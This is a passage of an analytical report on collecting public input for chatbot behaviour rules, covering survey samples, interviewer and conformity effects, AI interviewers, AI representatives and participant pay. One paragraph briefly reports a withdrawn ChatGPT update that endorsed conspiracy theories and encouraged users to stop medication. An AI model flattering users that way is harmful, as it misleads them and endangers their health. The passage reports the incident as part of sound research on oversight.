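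The British sample gave similar results. However, the researchers drew the panels from the same people the panels were choosing for, so larger panels were bound to get closer to the sample's favourite. The effect of panel size is therefore largely sampling error. The results for panels from a single group are more informative, but they have two possible explanations. Men and women might want different answers to the same question, or they might ask about different things and favour the model that handles their subjects best. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

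The panels also chose among finished models from 2023, which differed in general quality as well as in values. A panel that writes rules for one model has a different task, and the panels in this experiment held no discussion. The experiment still gives a good reason not to let a dozen people set a default for everyone, however well they represent their own community.

### Half of them wanted the truth

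The PRISM survey also asked participants to write a few sentences instructing an AI how to behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted all 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, mentioned by 49% of participants, followed by warmth and friendliness (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and safety (21%).

People who asked for truth meant different things by it. Most asked only for facts or accuracy. Some wanted every side of a question so that they could make up their own minds, while others wanted expert consensus with reliable sources. A smaller group referred to science, peer review or fact-checking. Some wanted the chatbot to "reject political correctness if it hinders knowledge", which could easily conflict with a request for expert consensus. All of these people would support a rule that a chatbot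 should be truthful, but they would disagree about whether the chatbot had followed it.

Participants disagreed openly on other subjects. About 15% mentioned whether a chatbot should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not, with the rest unsure or mixed. Safety restrictions came up in 11% of answers, of which 65% favoured them and 23% opposed them. Many people also set conditions, such as no abusive language unless the user asks for it, which they can't express by choosing between two answers.

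Although only 49% mentioned truth, the others may care about it too, since the answers averaged 40 words and people wrote whatever came to mind. Elsewhere in the survey, Kirk and colleagues had asked participants to rate the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factual answers and helpful answers each averaged 89, and well-written ones 87. Participants therefore shared values besides truthfulness, though it was the only one that many raised unprompted. They disagreed widely about how important it was for a chatbot to reflect their own values, which averaged only 54.

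The sorting also depended partly on judgement. A second researcher independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the agreement score was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The make-up of the sample probably affected the ranking too. People with postgraduate degrees were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for such patterns without a prior hypothesis, so some may be due to chance. But if this one is real, a panel with many graduates would put truth further ahead of politeness than the general public would.

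People who want the truth don't always recognise it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations and found 12 answers that made factual claims, of which nine contained at least one error. In two cases the participant had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. Another participant dismissed accurate answers about Covid vaccines as propaganda. A model trained on these people's ratings would have learned something they hadn't asked for. In a discussion, a moderator could at least ask what would convince them that an answer was true.

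### Who is missing

PRISM was more diverse than most earlier datasets of its kind, but all its participants were online workers who spoke English. Nobody in it lived in India or China, which together have about a third of the world's people. Of the 1,500 participants, 762 were non-religious, 31 were Muslim and five were Hindu. The researchers could do little about this by recruiting through Prolific alone, because every eligible worker it had in Africa at the time lived in South Africa.

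Paid dialogue excludes some of the same people, and a video session also requires a good connection and a private place to talk. OpenAI lists recruiting across the digital divide among the difficulties its ten grant teams faced. Some of those teams found that online recruits were more optimistic about AI, so the people they couldn't reach may well have been more sceptical.

Time is another obstacle. STELA took each person two hours, most of it at a fixed time. A night-shift nurse or a parent of small children may find that impossible, although either could vote on statements during a break. Organisers who want to include them can run sessions at different hours, provide childcare or go to a workplace, but these measures make each participant more expensive to recruit. The pay also affects who joins.

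Language matters more in a discussion than in a vote. Someone who reads English well enough to choose between two answers may not speak it well enough to argue with fluent speakers. Separate sessions in each language solve this, but the groups then need an interpreter to talk to each other, and someone has to translate the transcripts before anyone can compare them.

Some organisers also exclude people who know little about AI, as Huang and colleagues did. This makes the data cleaner, but it removes people who will still have to live with AI. Organisers could teach them instead. Tech Policy Press' *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* reports on a public assembly in the United States where, by the end, nearly all the participants said they knew enough to explain what AI is and does. They also agreed that a system that violates people's human or civil rights does serious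 harm, even if it is "technically correct".

Some people will stay away whatever organisers do, and readers can't tell from the number of participants how far this might skew the results. Organisers could help by publishing how many people they invited, how many declined and how many dropped out, along with whatever they know about each group.

### Who speaks for a community?

Before inviting a community, organisers have to decide who belongs to it. PRISM's participants described their ethnicity in their own words and gave 264 different answers. The researchers first used a language model to sort these into a handful of categories, but it made errors, such as assigning "White" to someone who had written "American". They then checked every label by hand. STELA's "Southeast Asian" groups could also combine very different people, such as a Vietnamese refugee, a Filipino nurse and a third-generation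 Thai American, who might share few concerns about chatbots.

Organisers can recruit ordinary members or approach organisations that work with them. An ordinary member knows what it's like to belong to the community but has no mandate to speak for anyone else. An organisation has seen hundreds of cases and can often describe problems that no single member would notice. But its staff may be better educated than the people it serves, and it may have funders or a political position to protect. The health organisations behind the Samiksha test in India disagreed about whether a chatbot should reassure people or give them all the facts. If the researchers had asked only one organisation, they might have mistaken its policy for the community's wishes.

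Involving both community organisations and individual members is better than relying on either alone. Organisations can help find participants and explain the background, and members can then discuss the questions without the organisation's staff present. The dialogue's organisers should also look for community members who have no contact with the organisation, since people who have fallen out with a community's leaders are unlikely to be on their mailing list.

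People recruited from the same community can still disagree with each other. Zhang and colleagues found more disagreement within countries than between them, and the same is probably true of many smaller groups. Suppose ten members of a religious community discuss how a chatbot should answer a teenager who has doubts about the faith. Seven want it to refer the teenager to a religious leader, and three, all under 25, want it to listen without steering. A report that "the community" wants a referral would leave out the views of the participants closest in age to the teenager.

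The three younger members are also a minority within a minority. A developer who set out to hear a marginalised group could end up helping its majority overrule them. Organisers can reduce this risk by recording who disagreed and why, and by holding a separate session for members with less power, such as young people or women. They can also report that "seven of ten participants wanted a referral, and the younger ones objected" instead of "the community wants a referral". The first wording is less impressive, but it's accurate and more useful to a developer.

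STELA's method has an advantage here, because a single participant's objection could become a rule. But a published rule doesn't show whether one person or everyone in the room supported it.

### Three versions of "the public"

*Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) raises these problems about public feedback on AI in general. Jessica Dai wrote the essay after running a workshop on the subject at Berkeley in August 2026. Dai believes that people outside the AI industry have important things to say about their experiences with AI and that decision-makers seldom listen. But Dai also accepts that "the public" can mean quite different people, and that the choice of whom to include affects which concerns seem important.

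Participants could stand for the users of a product. Users' chat logs and forum posts show what people do with a chatbot when no researcher is involved, but not why someone asked a question or what happened afterwards. They also leave out people who are affected but aren't users, such as a patient whose doctor relies on an AI to take notes. *Experimental Publics* applies the 1920s debate between the philosopher John Dewey and the journalist Walter Lippmann to generative AI. Dewey thought of a public as the people whom others' actions indirectly affect, so in his view the patient belongs to the public as much as the doctor does.

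Another candidate is participants in studies and polls. Researchers can choose exactly what to ask them, but the setting is less natural, and it's unclear how well the participants represent anyone else. Dai thinks polls are still useful for broad judgements, though probably only to one significant figure. At that precision, about half of PRISM participants mentioned truth.

A company that consults only its users can get the opposite answer from one that consults the whole country. Dai describes poll results presented at the workshop in which AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

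The third candidate is anyone who wants to report a problem. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose a system in which people affected by an AI product report bad experiences, and an organisation combines the reports, looks for patterns and acts on them. They point out that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained online that it had endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. The complaints worked partly because the examples were striking enough to spread. A fault that affects few people or makes a dull story might never attract attention.

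Unlike quotas and purposive samples, reporting doesn't require organisers to guess in advance who will be affected, but people differ in how readily they report. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice to 200 of 10,000 English speakers and 400 of 10,000 Spanish speakers. If 10% of the affected English speakers and 3% of the affected Spanish speakers report it, the organisation receives 20 reports from English speakers and 12 from Spanish speakers. The chatbot would then appear safer for Spanish speakers, even though it gave harmful advice to twice as many of them.

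Dai and colleagues treat differences in reporting as a central research problem and leave open whether their system would help "counterpublics", a term from political theory for groups of marginalised people who build knowledge and act on it together. Reporting could serve these groups badly if they are the least likely to report.

Paid dialogue could make up for some of this. In the example above, an organiser could invite Spanish speakers who use the chatbot, including people who have never complained, and ask what went wrong and why they didn't report it. The reports could also help organisers decide what to discuss and whom to invite, so they rely less on their own guesses about which communities matter.

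## How much do the interviewer and the group change the answers?

Even when the right people take part, a dialogue may not record what they think. An interviewer effect is a difference in answers caused by who asks the questions, or how, rather than by the participant's own views. The interviewer can be a person or an AI, and group moderators count as interviewers.

Organisers can steer a dialogue at several points, often without meaning to. The table shows how this might happen in the invented discussion among people who look after elderly parents.

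| Where | How it could change the carers' answers | How organisers could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Examples shown | Carers who see only curt answers ask for warmth | Draw a different random set of examples for each group |
| Wording | "Should it protect your father?" wins more support than "Should it overrule your father?" | Vary the wording at random |
| Follow-up questions | The moderator asks for detail after complaints but not after praise | Count the follow-ups after each kind of remark |
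| Interviewer's identity | A carer admits less resentment to a moderator who is a nurse | Assign moderators to groups at random |
| Known sponsor | Carers go easy on a chatbot whose maker is paying them | Name the sponsor before some sessions and after others |
| Summary | The writer keeps a complaint and drops its conditions | Have two people summarise separately, then ask the carers |

Participants who learn the sponsor's name only afterwards should be able to withdraw their answers. Organisers can't avoid most of the choices that may affect the answers. Someone has to decide what participants discuss or vote on, as researchers did when they picked the examples for STELA's moderated sessions and the 21 seed statements for Anthropic's public vote. But organisers can vary these choices and see whether the answers change.

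### How large are interviewer effects?

Beullens and Loosveldt (2016), in *Interviewer Effects in the European Social Survey*, trace awareness of interviewers' influence on answers back to a 1929 observation that interviewers interpreted the situation of homeless people through their own ideas. West and Blom (2017), in *Explaining Interviewer Effects*, review later research on how interviewers influence both who takes part in a survey and what people answer.

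Daikeler, Silber and colleagues (2017) explain that an interviewer's presence alone can lead people to underreport behaviour that others disapprove of. The interviewer's age, gender or manner may also affect the answers. In *How Does Age Shape Social Interactions*, Hu looks at age in the European Social Survey, a large study run every two years. Respondents seem to assume that an interviewer holds views about gender that are stereotypical of the interviewer's generation, and this can shape the views they express.

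Researchers measure interviewers' effect with a correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between interviewers. Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, give a range from 0.001 to 0.20 or more, with medians typically below 0.02.

A ρ of 0.02 sounds negligible. But on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, it means that one interviewer's results typically differ from the average interviewer's by about 7 percentage points, even with so many interviews that chance plays no part. (The variance of such answers is 0.25. Two per cent of that is 0.005, and its square root is about 0.07.)

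These differences partly cancel out when many interviewers share the work. If each one conducts *m* interviews, every answer tends to resemble the *m* − 1 others that the same interviewer collected. This increases the variance of the overall average by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 interviews per interviewer and a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. The 1,000 interviews therefore carry only as much information as about 336 independent ones (1,000 / 2.98). The next table shows how this effective sample size changes with the number of interviewers.

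| Interviewers for 1,000 interviews | Interviews each | Independent interviews they are worth if ρ = 0.02 | If ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 847 | 690 |
| 20 | 50 | 505 | 290 |
| 10 | 100 | 336 | 168 |
| 2 | 500 | 91 | 39 |

Questions about how a chatbot should behave are probably among those more prone to interviewer effects. *What types of survey questions are prone to interviewer effects?* compares 31,270 of these correlations, from 1,004 European Social Survey questions asked in 28 countries. Interviewer effects were especially large for questions about attitudes and other non-factual matters, and for questions late in the survey. Earlier research had also found more interviewer influence on sensitive, complex and open-ended questions. A moderator who talks with a group for 90 minutes has far more freedom than an interviewer who reads from a questionnaire, so 0.02 may be too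 low for a dialogue.

Holding interviewers to a fixed script would have a drawback, however. *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) cites several studies in which a conversational style reduced bias in answers to complex questions.

Interviewers can also create patterns that don't exist among the participants. Suppose two moderators talk to similar carers. One tends to draw out both worries about privacy and requests for human help, while the other draws out neither. In the combined transcripts, carers who worry about privacy will also seem to want human help, even if the two concerns are unrelated. Beullens and Loosveldt found that ignoring interviewer effects led researchers to overestimate relationships of this kind. Yet none of the 221 articles they checked that used the European Social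 Survey took these effects into account.

Randomly assigning respondents to interviewers is the best way to measure how much interviewers change the answers. Interviewers in national surveys usually work near home, so similarities among the answers one interviewer collects may reflect the neighbourhood as much as the interviewer. A dialogue has the same problem if one moderator takes all the evening groups, which attract people with daytime jobs.

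### When one AI interviews everyone

Using a single AI to interview thousands of people removes the differences between interviewers, but it doesn't remove bias. If the AI's way of asking pushes answers in one direction, it does so in every interview, so interviewing more people won't correct it.

Suppose 50% of people support a rule, and each of ten human interviewers shifts support by 4 points, five up and five down. Their combined result will still be close to 50%. An AI interviewer that shifts support up by 4 points will find 54%, whether it interviews 1,000 people or 100,000.

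The design effect leads to the same conclusion. As *m* grows, one interviewer's effective number of independent interviews approaches 1/ρ, which is 50 when ρ is 0.02. Nobody knows the right value of ρ for AI interviewers, which may vary less or more than people do. But an AI with the bias of a typical human interviewer would be off by about 7 percentage points on an evenly divided question, and nobody could detect the error from its transcripts alone.

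Organisers can only detect an interviewer's bias by comparing different interviewers. They could write ten versions of the AI interviewer's instructions, with different question orders, tones and follow-ups, and assign participants to them at random. If the versions produce different answers, the organisers can measure the spread and average the results across versions. Versions that run on the same model may still share a bias, so some should use another company's model, and human interviewers should conduct a random share of the interviews.

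A bias shared by all groups distorts comparisons between them less than it distorts overall levels of support. If the AI interviewer raises support by 4 points among both older and younger people, the gap between them stays the same. This no longer holds if the AI treats groups differently, for instance by asking more searching questions in English than in Tagalog.

### Candour, depth and leading questions

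Direct comparisons between AI and human interviewers are still rare and small. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned university students to a text chat with either a trained but non-expert human or an AI. The students discussed times when they had needed help with their studies. The analysis covers 41 interviews.

The AI asked more than twice as many questions per interview as the human interviewers and obtained about 65% more text. *AInterviewer* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, attributes the extra text to the AI composing each question much faster. Individual answers tended to be longer with a human interviewer, though this difference could be due to chance.

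Longer answers aren't necessarily deeper. Two people rated how specific a sample of the answers was on a five-point scale, and Guven and colleagues found no difference between AI and human interviews. But with so few participants, they couldn't rule out a gap of up to three-quarters of a point. The human interviewers had to type, so participants couldn't see or hear them, and a face-to-face interview might have gone deeper. But the AI was a very small model by current standards, and it malfunctioned so badly on the first day that the researchers discarded all four of its interviews from that day.

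Most of the evidence on candour concerns how comfortable respondents feel. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive topics, such as crime and personal finances, with an AI as with a person. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 participants felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. Some also gave shallower answers, because they felt less obliged to explain themselves to a machine.

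None of these studies checked the answers against facts, so they don't show whether people who felt comfortable told the truth. Only the students who talked to the AI skipped questions, 22 times in total. They may have felt free to refuse, or they may have made less effort. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) reports that people who were uncomfortable with an AI's questions often didn't tell it but mentioned the problem in a survey afterwards, so organisers who read only the transcripts would miss it.

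Guven and colleagues told both kinds of interviewer to avoid leading questions, but did not measure whether the interviewers complied. One sample exchange in their paper contains a leading question. A participant recalls first thinking about the green transition at about 20, and the interviewer then asks which specific event or experience at that age was responsible. This could lead the participant to name one even if there was none.

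Participants can't be relied on to notice leading questions, which work best when they seem natural. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated their AI interviewer as polite, clear and impartial, with a somewhat lower score for compassion, but these ratings show only that the AI seemed impartial to them. To check whether the questions were leading, researchers need to have people code them without knowing whether a person or an AI asked them.

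Not everyone finds an AI interviewer's follow-up questions useful, although they are supposed to be its advantage over a questionnaire. Of 66 respondents in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), only 13 reported that follow-ups helped them give more detail. Another 13 complained of repetitive questions, and 15 missed talking to a person. The researchers also warn that AI-written summaries can leave out or alter details, so organisers should keep the full transcripts.

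### Anthropic's interviews with its users

The largest AI-run interview studies come from Anthropic, which sells the AI that conducts them. In December 2025, the company introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that drafts an interview plan for researchers to edit, conducts interviews of 10 to 15 minutes, and helps to analyse them (Anthropic, 2025). In its first test, it interviewed 1,250 professionals about using AI at work. Nearly 98% rated their satisfaction at 5 or higher on a seven-point scale, and 99% said they would recommend the format.

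The test had no human interviewers for comparison, but Anthropic could compare what people said with how people use Claude. In the interviews, 65% described AI's main role as helping them do a task, and 35% as doing the task for them. In Claude conversations, the figures were 47% and 49%. Anthropic offers several explanations, including that the two groups differed and that users may rework Claude's output after the chat ends. People may also have preferred to describe themselves as in charge. Anthropic acknowledges that participants knew an AI was asking them about AI, which could have changed their answers.

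A second, far larger study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), reports on interviews with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages, all conducted within one week. Claude asked the questions and sorted the answers into categories. If Claude's bias as an interviewer were as large as a typical person's (ρ = 0.02), the design effect would make these interviews only as useful as about 50 independent ones for estimating a percentage.

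One possible source of bias is the order of the questions. Every interview asked about hopes for AI before concerns, and Anthropic accepts that this may have led people to dwell on the positive. It argues that the order can't explain everything, because the link between particular hopes and the matching fears was much stronger for some topics than for others. That is a fair argument about the links, but it doesn't show whether 67% of people would still have viewed AI positively if the order had been reversed. Asking half of the participants about their concerns first would have settled this with little extra effort.

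The follow-up questions also changed what people seemed to want. Many began by talking about productivity but turned to other things when the interviewer asked what they hoped it would make possible. For example, a wish to automate emails became a wish for more time with family. The question may have uncovered a deeper reason, but it may also have implied that efficiency was too shallow an answer. A developer acting on the first answer would build a better email tool, while one acting on the second might want the chatbot to encourage people to log off.

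The study is much stronger as a collection of experiences than as a poll. A mute user in Ukraine described building a text-to-speech program with Claude to talk with friends, and biased questions wouldn't make that story less informative. But all the participants already used Claude, and its maker ran the study, so people with serious objections to the company were unlikely to take part.

### Agreement in public and in private

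Participants in a group influence each other too. Deliberation is meant to produce some of this influence, but people also go along with a majority to avoid standing out.

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) measured how much a group changes people's answers, using 165 participants in Russia. Participants faced moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the same answer. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors chose the answer that most people would consider wrong. The participant answered aloud after hearing several of the actors, then wrote an answer on a private form.

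In this group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the private ones. Other participants heard answers from what they believed was an AI, though a member of staff was playing recordings. Their spoken and private answers differed only 0.8% of the time when the "AI" gave just its choice, and 2.6% when it also gave a reason.

The 56% is close to a worst case, because real groups are rarely unanimous and don't usually defend the less acceptable answer on purpose. It is still a strong reason to collect private ratings after a discussion and to be careful with rules based only on what people said aloud.

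The "AI" that gave reasons moved people about as much as the human majority did, and far more than the one that gave only its choice. People wrote down the same answers in private, so Venerina and colleagues conclude that they had really changed their minds. In any dialogue with an AI moderator, private ratings can therefore reveal when people are giving in to a group, but not when the AI has persuaded them with a poor argument.

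### When do people change their minds?

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tracked people's opinions throughout a discussion. They put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three for a text discussion of a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. For seven minutes beforehand, some participants talked to an AI that asked about their reasons and how an opponent might think, without arguing for either side. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

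The AI conversations led to better discussions. About 62% of the groups that prepared with the AI scored above the median video group on a standard index, which rewards giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for agreement. The benefit was mostly in groups whose members disagreed. The same model that helped people prepare also scored the discussions, so its scores may have been biased towards a style it had encouraged, though the researchers checked a sample of 108 messages by hand.

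Participants rated their support for the policy on a seven-point scale at the start, after the preparation and after the discussion. The table shows how much their ratings changed on average, in either direction.

| Preparation | Moved during preparation | Moved from start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| AI conversation | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Writing alone | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 0.24 | 0.79 |

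Opinions changed by about the same amount in total however people prepared, and the AI conversation only made some of the change happen earlier. Li and colleagues also cite research on citizens' juries, in which members' attitudes changed more while they gathered information and reflected than during the formal discussion. Organisers who measure opinions only before and after the whole event can't tell which part changed them, and it could be the briefing material, which the organisers wrote.

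About 17% of the video group changed their rating after watching seven minutes of irrelevant material. A count of the participants who changed their minds during a dialogue should subtract this kind of inconsistency.

The distance between a group's two most extreme members also shrank in all three conditions, and it shrank most in the groups that had prepared with the AI. The final ratings were anonymous, which makes open social pressure a less likely explanation. But the trial doesn't show how much of this change the discussion caused, because every participant joined one, or how long the change lasted, because nobody answered again weeks later.

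### Letting an AI speak for you

Some people can't or don't want to join a discussion, and an AI could take their place. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with 746 Americans. Participants divided a budget among four priorities in an area of AI safety. Under AI and privacy, for example, they could fund limits on government surveillance or personal ownership of data.

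Each participant tried three processes in random order. In one, direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents that played other members of the public. In another, an AI interviewed the participant and then debated on their behalf. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote a policy without any debate.

All three processes changed how participants would divide the money. Their own allocations moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they argued for themselves in direct discussion, and almost as much, 13.9 points, when an AI representative debated for them. Much of the change may have come from thinking about the subject for the first time, or from inconsistency, which the study couldn't measure because everyone went through one of the processes.

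Participants gave direct discussion an average satisfaction score of 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for the AI representative and 6.1 for the single AI. However, the "direct discussion" never involved another human. When the researchers asked people to imagine discussing the matter with other humans, half preferred the AI representative.

Using AI agents to represent people also creates new ways to distort the result. In nearly 6,000 simulated debates, agents had more influence on the final budget if their instructions were to write long messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude also had more influence. A participant who knows this can gain influence over more considerate people by telling their agent to be stubborn. Anthis and colleagues report that 80% of the human participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

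The Habermas Machine (2024) uses AI to mediate between human participants. The AI drafts group statements from their opinions and their criticisms of earlier drafts. Anthis and colleagues note that participants often prefer these statements to those of human mediators. This is evidence that the AI writes acceptable statements, but people can accept a statement without changing their minds, and a statement that everyone likes may leave out the point they disagreed on.

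### Which answer should count?

If people say one thing before a discussion and another afterwards, a developer has to decide which answer to use.

The case for the first answer is that it is closer to what the public thinks. Most users of a chatbot will never attend a discussion about it. Even if organisers choose participants who match the population, those participants no longer resemble it after 90 minutes of briefing and argument. The organisers, the moderator and the most talkative participant also have less chance to influence the first answer.

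Supporters of the considered answer reply that the first answer may hardly be an opinion, because people often make it up on the spot, as the video group's changes suggest. People may also not know what their preference would lead to. A carer might like a chatbot that always reassures her, until another carer describes how reassurance delayed a diagnosis. That risk existed when she first answered, but she only takes it into account in her second answer.

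A small group's considered answer can become a way to overrule everyone else. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) distinguishes guidance that users consent to from goals that others define or enforce on their behalf. A user might ask a chatbot to discourage late-night scrolling because that fits the user's long-term aims. If a panel decided after careful discussion that everyone needs this, most users would experience it as interference, however good the panel's reasons.

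First answers from a large sample are a good guide to tone, length and other matters that affect only the user and are easy to judge from an example. Considered answers are more useful when a rule affects other people or has consequences that a single answer doesn't reveal. An example is a rule on whether a chatbot should alert an elderly user's family when the user stops taking medicine. Even then, the developer should use the considered answers only if there is evidence that participants learned something and didn't simply give in.

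### Telling learning from pressure

Organisers can separate the two, at least roughly, with private ratings, a delayed follow-up and a control group that has no discussion. Suppose they ask people whether a chatbot should alert the family, with these invented results:

| | Support before | Spoken support at the end | Private support at the end | Private support a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
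| Discussion | 40% | 65% | 55% | 52% |
| No discussion | 40% | – | 43% | 43% |

Support seems to rise by 25 points in the discussion. But 10 of those points disappear when people answer privately, which suggests they were going along with the group. Another 3 fade within a month. Support also rises by 3 points among people who had no discussion, perhaps because the first survey made them think. Subtracting those 3 points as well leaves a lasting effect of 9 points.

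Those 9 points may still not reflect learning, since people can also remember a false claim for a month. Organisers could check by asking participants factual questions and having them explain the other side's best argument. They could also give a third set of people the briefing material without a discussion. If support rises just as much among them, the discussion contributed little to the increase.

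A small dialogue can't measure an effect of this size, because reliably telling 52% from 43% takes about 480 people on each side of the comparison. The discussion side needs even more, because group members influence each other and so the design effect applies to them too. In groups of six, a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between members' answers gives a design effect of 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5, so 600 participants give as much information as 400 independent ones.

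Organisers of smaller dialogues can still collect private ratings before and after the discussion, give the developer both sets, and contact participants again a month later. They can also ask each participant which answer the developer should use, since someone who felt pressured to agree may choose their earlier answer and someone who learned something will probably choose the later one.

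## What should participants be paid, and what does the money buy?

Private ratings, follow-up surveys and larger samples all require more of participants' time, so organisers have to decide how much to pay per hour. In 2023, Bergman and colleagues paid STELA's participants $75 an hour, while the raters who compared the two models trained by Huang and colleagues received at least $15.50, California's minimum wage at the time.

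More recent rates come mainly from recruiters and job adverts. Mercor, which supplies workers to AI developers, publishes a guide called *AI Trainer Salary*. Fortune (2026) and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) are news reports on the same business, and AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks advertised pay.

| Work | When | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
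| STELA's group discussions | December 2022 to March 2023 | $75 | Bergman and colleagues |
| Comparing two chatbots | 2023 | At least $15.50 | Huang and colleagues |
| PRISM's survey and conversations | November to December 2023 | £9 | Kirk and colleagues |
| AI training work of all kinds | Early 2026 | $31 on average, from $12 to over $200 | Mercor |
| Jobs listed by Mercor | January 2026 | $10 to $150 | Fortune |
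| Civil rights law | October 2026 | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Law, medicine and finance | December 2026 | $24 to $300, depending on the platform | AITraining.jobs |

Generalists, who grade answers to everyday questions, probably do the work closest to a community dialogue. Most of their contracts have paid $40 to $70 an hour, according to a Mercor listing. STELA's $75 was therefore generous for 2023 and would still be slightly above the going rate.

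Advertised rates can overstate what people earn. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists waiting for work and unpaid training among the workers' problems. Someone who works 20 paid hours at $31 an hour but spends another five unpaid hours waiting and training earns $24.80 an hour. STELA, by contrast, paid participants for the half-hour survey they completed before the discussion.

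The same rate can also be low in one country and high in another. PRISM's £9 an hour was less than the £10.42 minimum wage for British employees aged 23 and over, which doesn't cover self-employed online workers. In South Africa, £9 was roughly eight times the minimum wage.

### The cost of a rule and the cost of a rating

STELA paid each of its 44 participants $150 for two hours. The total was $6,600, or about $174 for each of the 38 rules. PRISM's task took 70 minutes on average, which at £9 an hour comes to £10.50 per person and about £15,750 for 1,500 people. They rated 68,371 answers, so each rating cost about £0.23.

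At about $1.25 to the pound, STELA's participant payments would have bought some 23,000 PRISM ratings, or about 600 for each rule. That ratio doesn't measure the relative value of rules and ratings, because a rating is evidence of one person's view of one answer, while an AI judge can apply a rule to any number of answers for less than a cent each. If a developer used a $174 rule to label 1,000 pairs, participants' pay would come to about 17 cents per label, but all the labels would rest on one reading of the discussion.

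The cost per rule also depends on how researchers count rules. If they merge three similar rules into one, the cost per rule rises even though they have learned just as much. Later sessions will probably produce fewer new concerns than the first ones, so the average is a poor guide to the cost of the next rule. PRISM's figure has a similar weakness, because the £10.50 also paid for a survey and written feedback.

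Both figures leave out most of the work. STELA also needed an outside recruiter, a moderator who understood language models, expert reviewers and the researchers' own time. PRISM needed a custom website with live connections to 21 models. Attackers flooded the site with traffic twice during data collection.

### A sample budget

The budget below is for eight discussions with six people each, a little larger than STELA. Participants spend half an hour preparing, 90 minutes in discussion and half an hour checking the draft rules a month later. The $75 rate comes from STELA, and the other figures are assumptions that organisers should replace with local prices.

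| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 48 people × 2.5 hours × $75 | $9,000 |
| Reserves in case someone doesn't turn up | 8 people × 1 hour × $75 | $600 |
| Recruitment | 48 people × $100 | $4,800 |
| Childcare, internet access and similar costs | 48 people × $50 | $2,400 |
| Moderator | 8 sessions × 4 hours × $150 | $4,800 |
| Preparing sample conversations | 40 hours × $60 | $2,400 |
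| Transcribing and checking | 12 recorded hours × $120 | $1,440 |
| Drafting rules | 2 researchers × 60 hours × $60 | $7,200 |
| Outside review | 4 experts × 5 hours × $150 | $3,000 |
| Coordination | 80 hours × $50 | $4,000 |
| Contingency | 10% | $3,964 |
| **Total** | | **$43,604** |

Participants and reserves receive $9,600, or 22% of the total. If the programme produced 40 rules, each would cost about $1,090, six times the cost per rule based on STELA's participant payments alone. The total is less than half of the $100,000 that OpenAI gave each of its ten grant teams in 2023.

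Halving participants' pay to $37.50 an hour would reduce the total cost by only $5,280, or 12%, including the contingency. Replacing the moderator with an AI would save no more than that. Adding a second language would cost much more, because it would require another moderator and translation.

The budget doesn't cover training a model, paying a comparison group, or secure storage for recordings, which the organisers would need to have already. A community organisation usually can't treat its researchers' time as free, the way a university or company might.

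### What higher pay changes

Most of the experiments on pay and quality used small online tasks. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts offered workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such tasks, different amounts to put traffic-camera images in chronological order. Higher pay led people to sort more images, but no more accurately. Better-paid workers also thought the work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others.

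Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) tested bonuses for good work in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. The bonuses improved quality in tasks where trying harder helps, such as proofreading, if they were large enough to notice. They made no difference in other tasks.

Effort helps in part of a dialogue, since participants can read the examples carefully or skim them. But a bonus would require someone to decide which contributions were good. If the moderator rewarded "thoughtful" remarks, participants would soon work out what the organisers considered thoughtful. A flat fee avoids this problem. Since everyone attends for the same length of time, higher pay can't buy more work, so it probably mainly affects who accepts, who turns up and who comes back a month later.

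Paying participants can make the volunteers more representative of their community. In a hypothetical example, organisers invite 1,000 members of a community, of whom 200 are enthusiastic about AI. Without pay, 10% of the enthusiasts and 1% of the others accept, giving 20 enthusiasts and 8 others. At $150 each, 15% of the enthusiasts and 8% of the others accept, giving 30 and 64. The share of enthusiasts among the volunteers falls from 71% to 32%, much closer to their 20% share of the community. Organisers could measure the real effect by randomly offering different fees and comparing who accepts.

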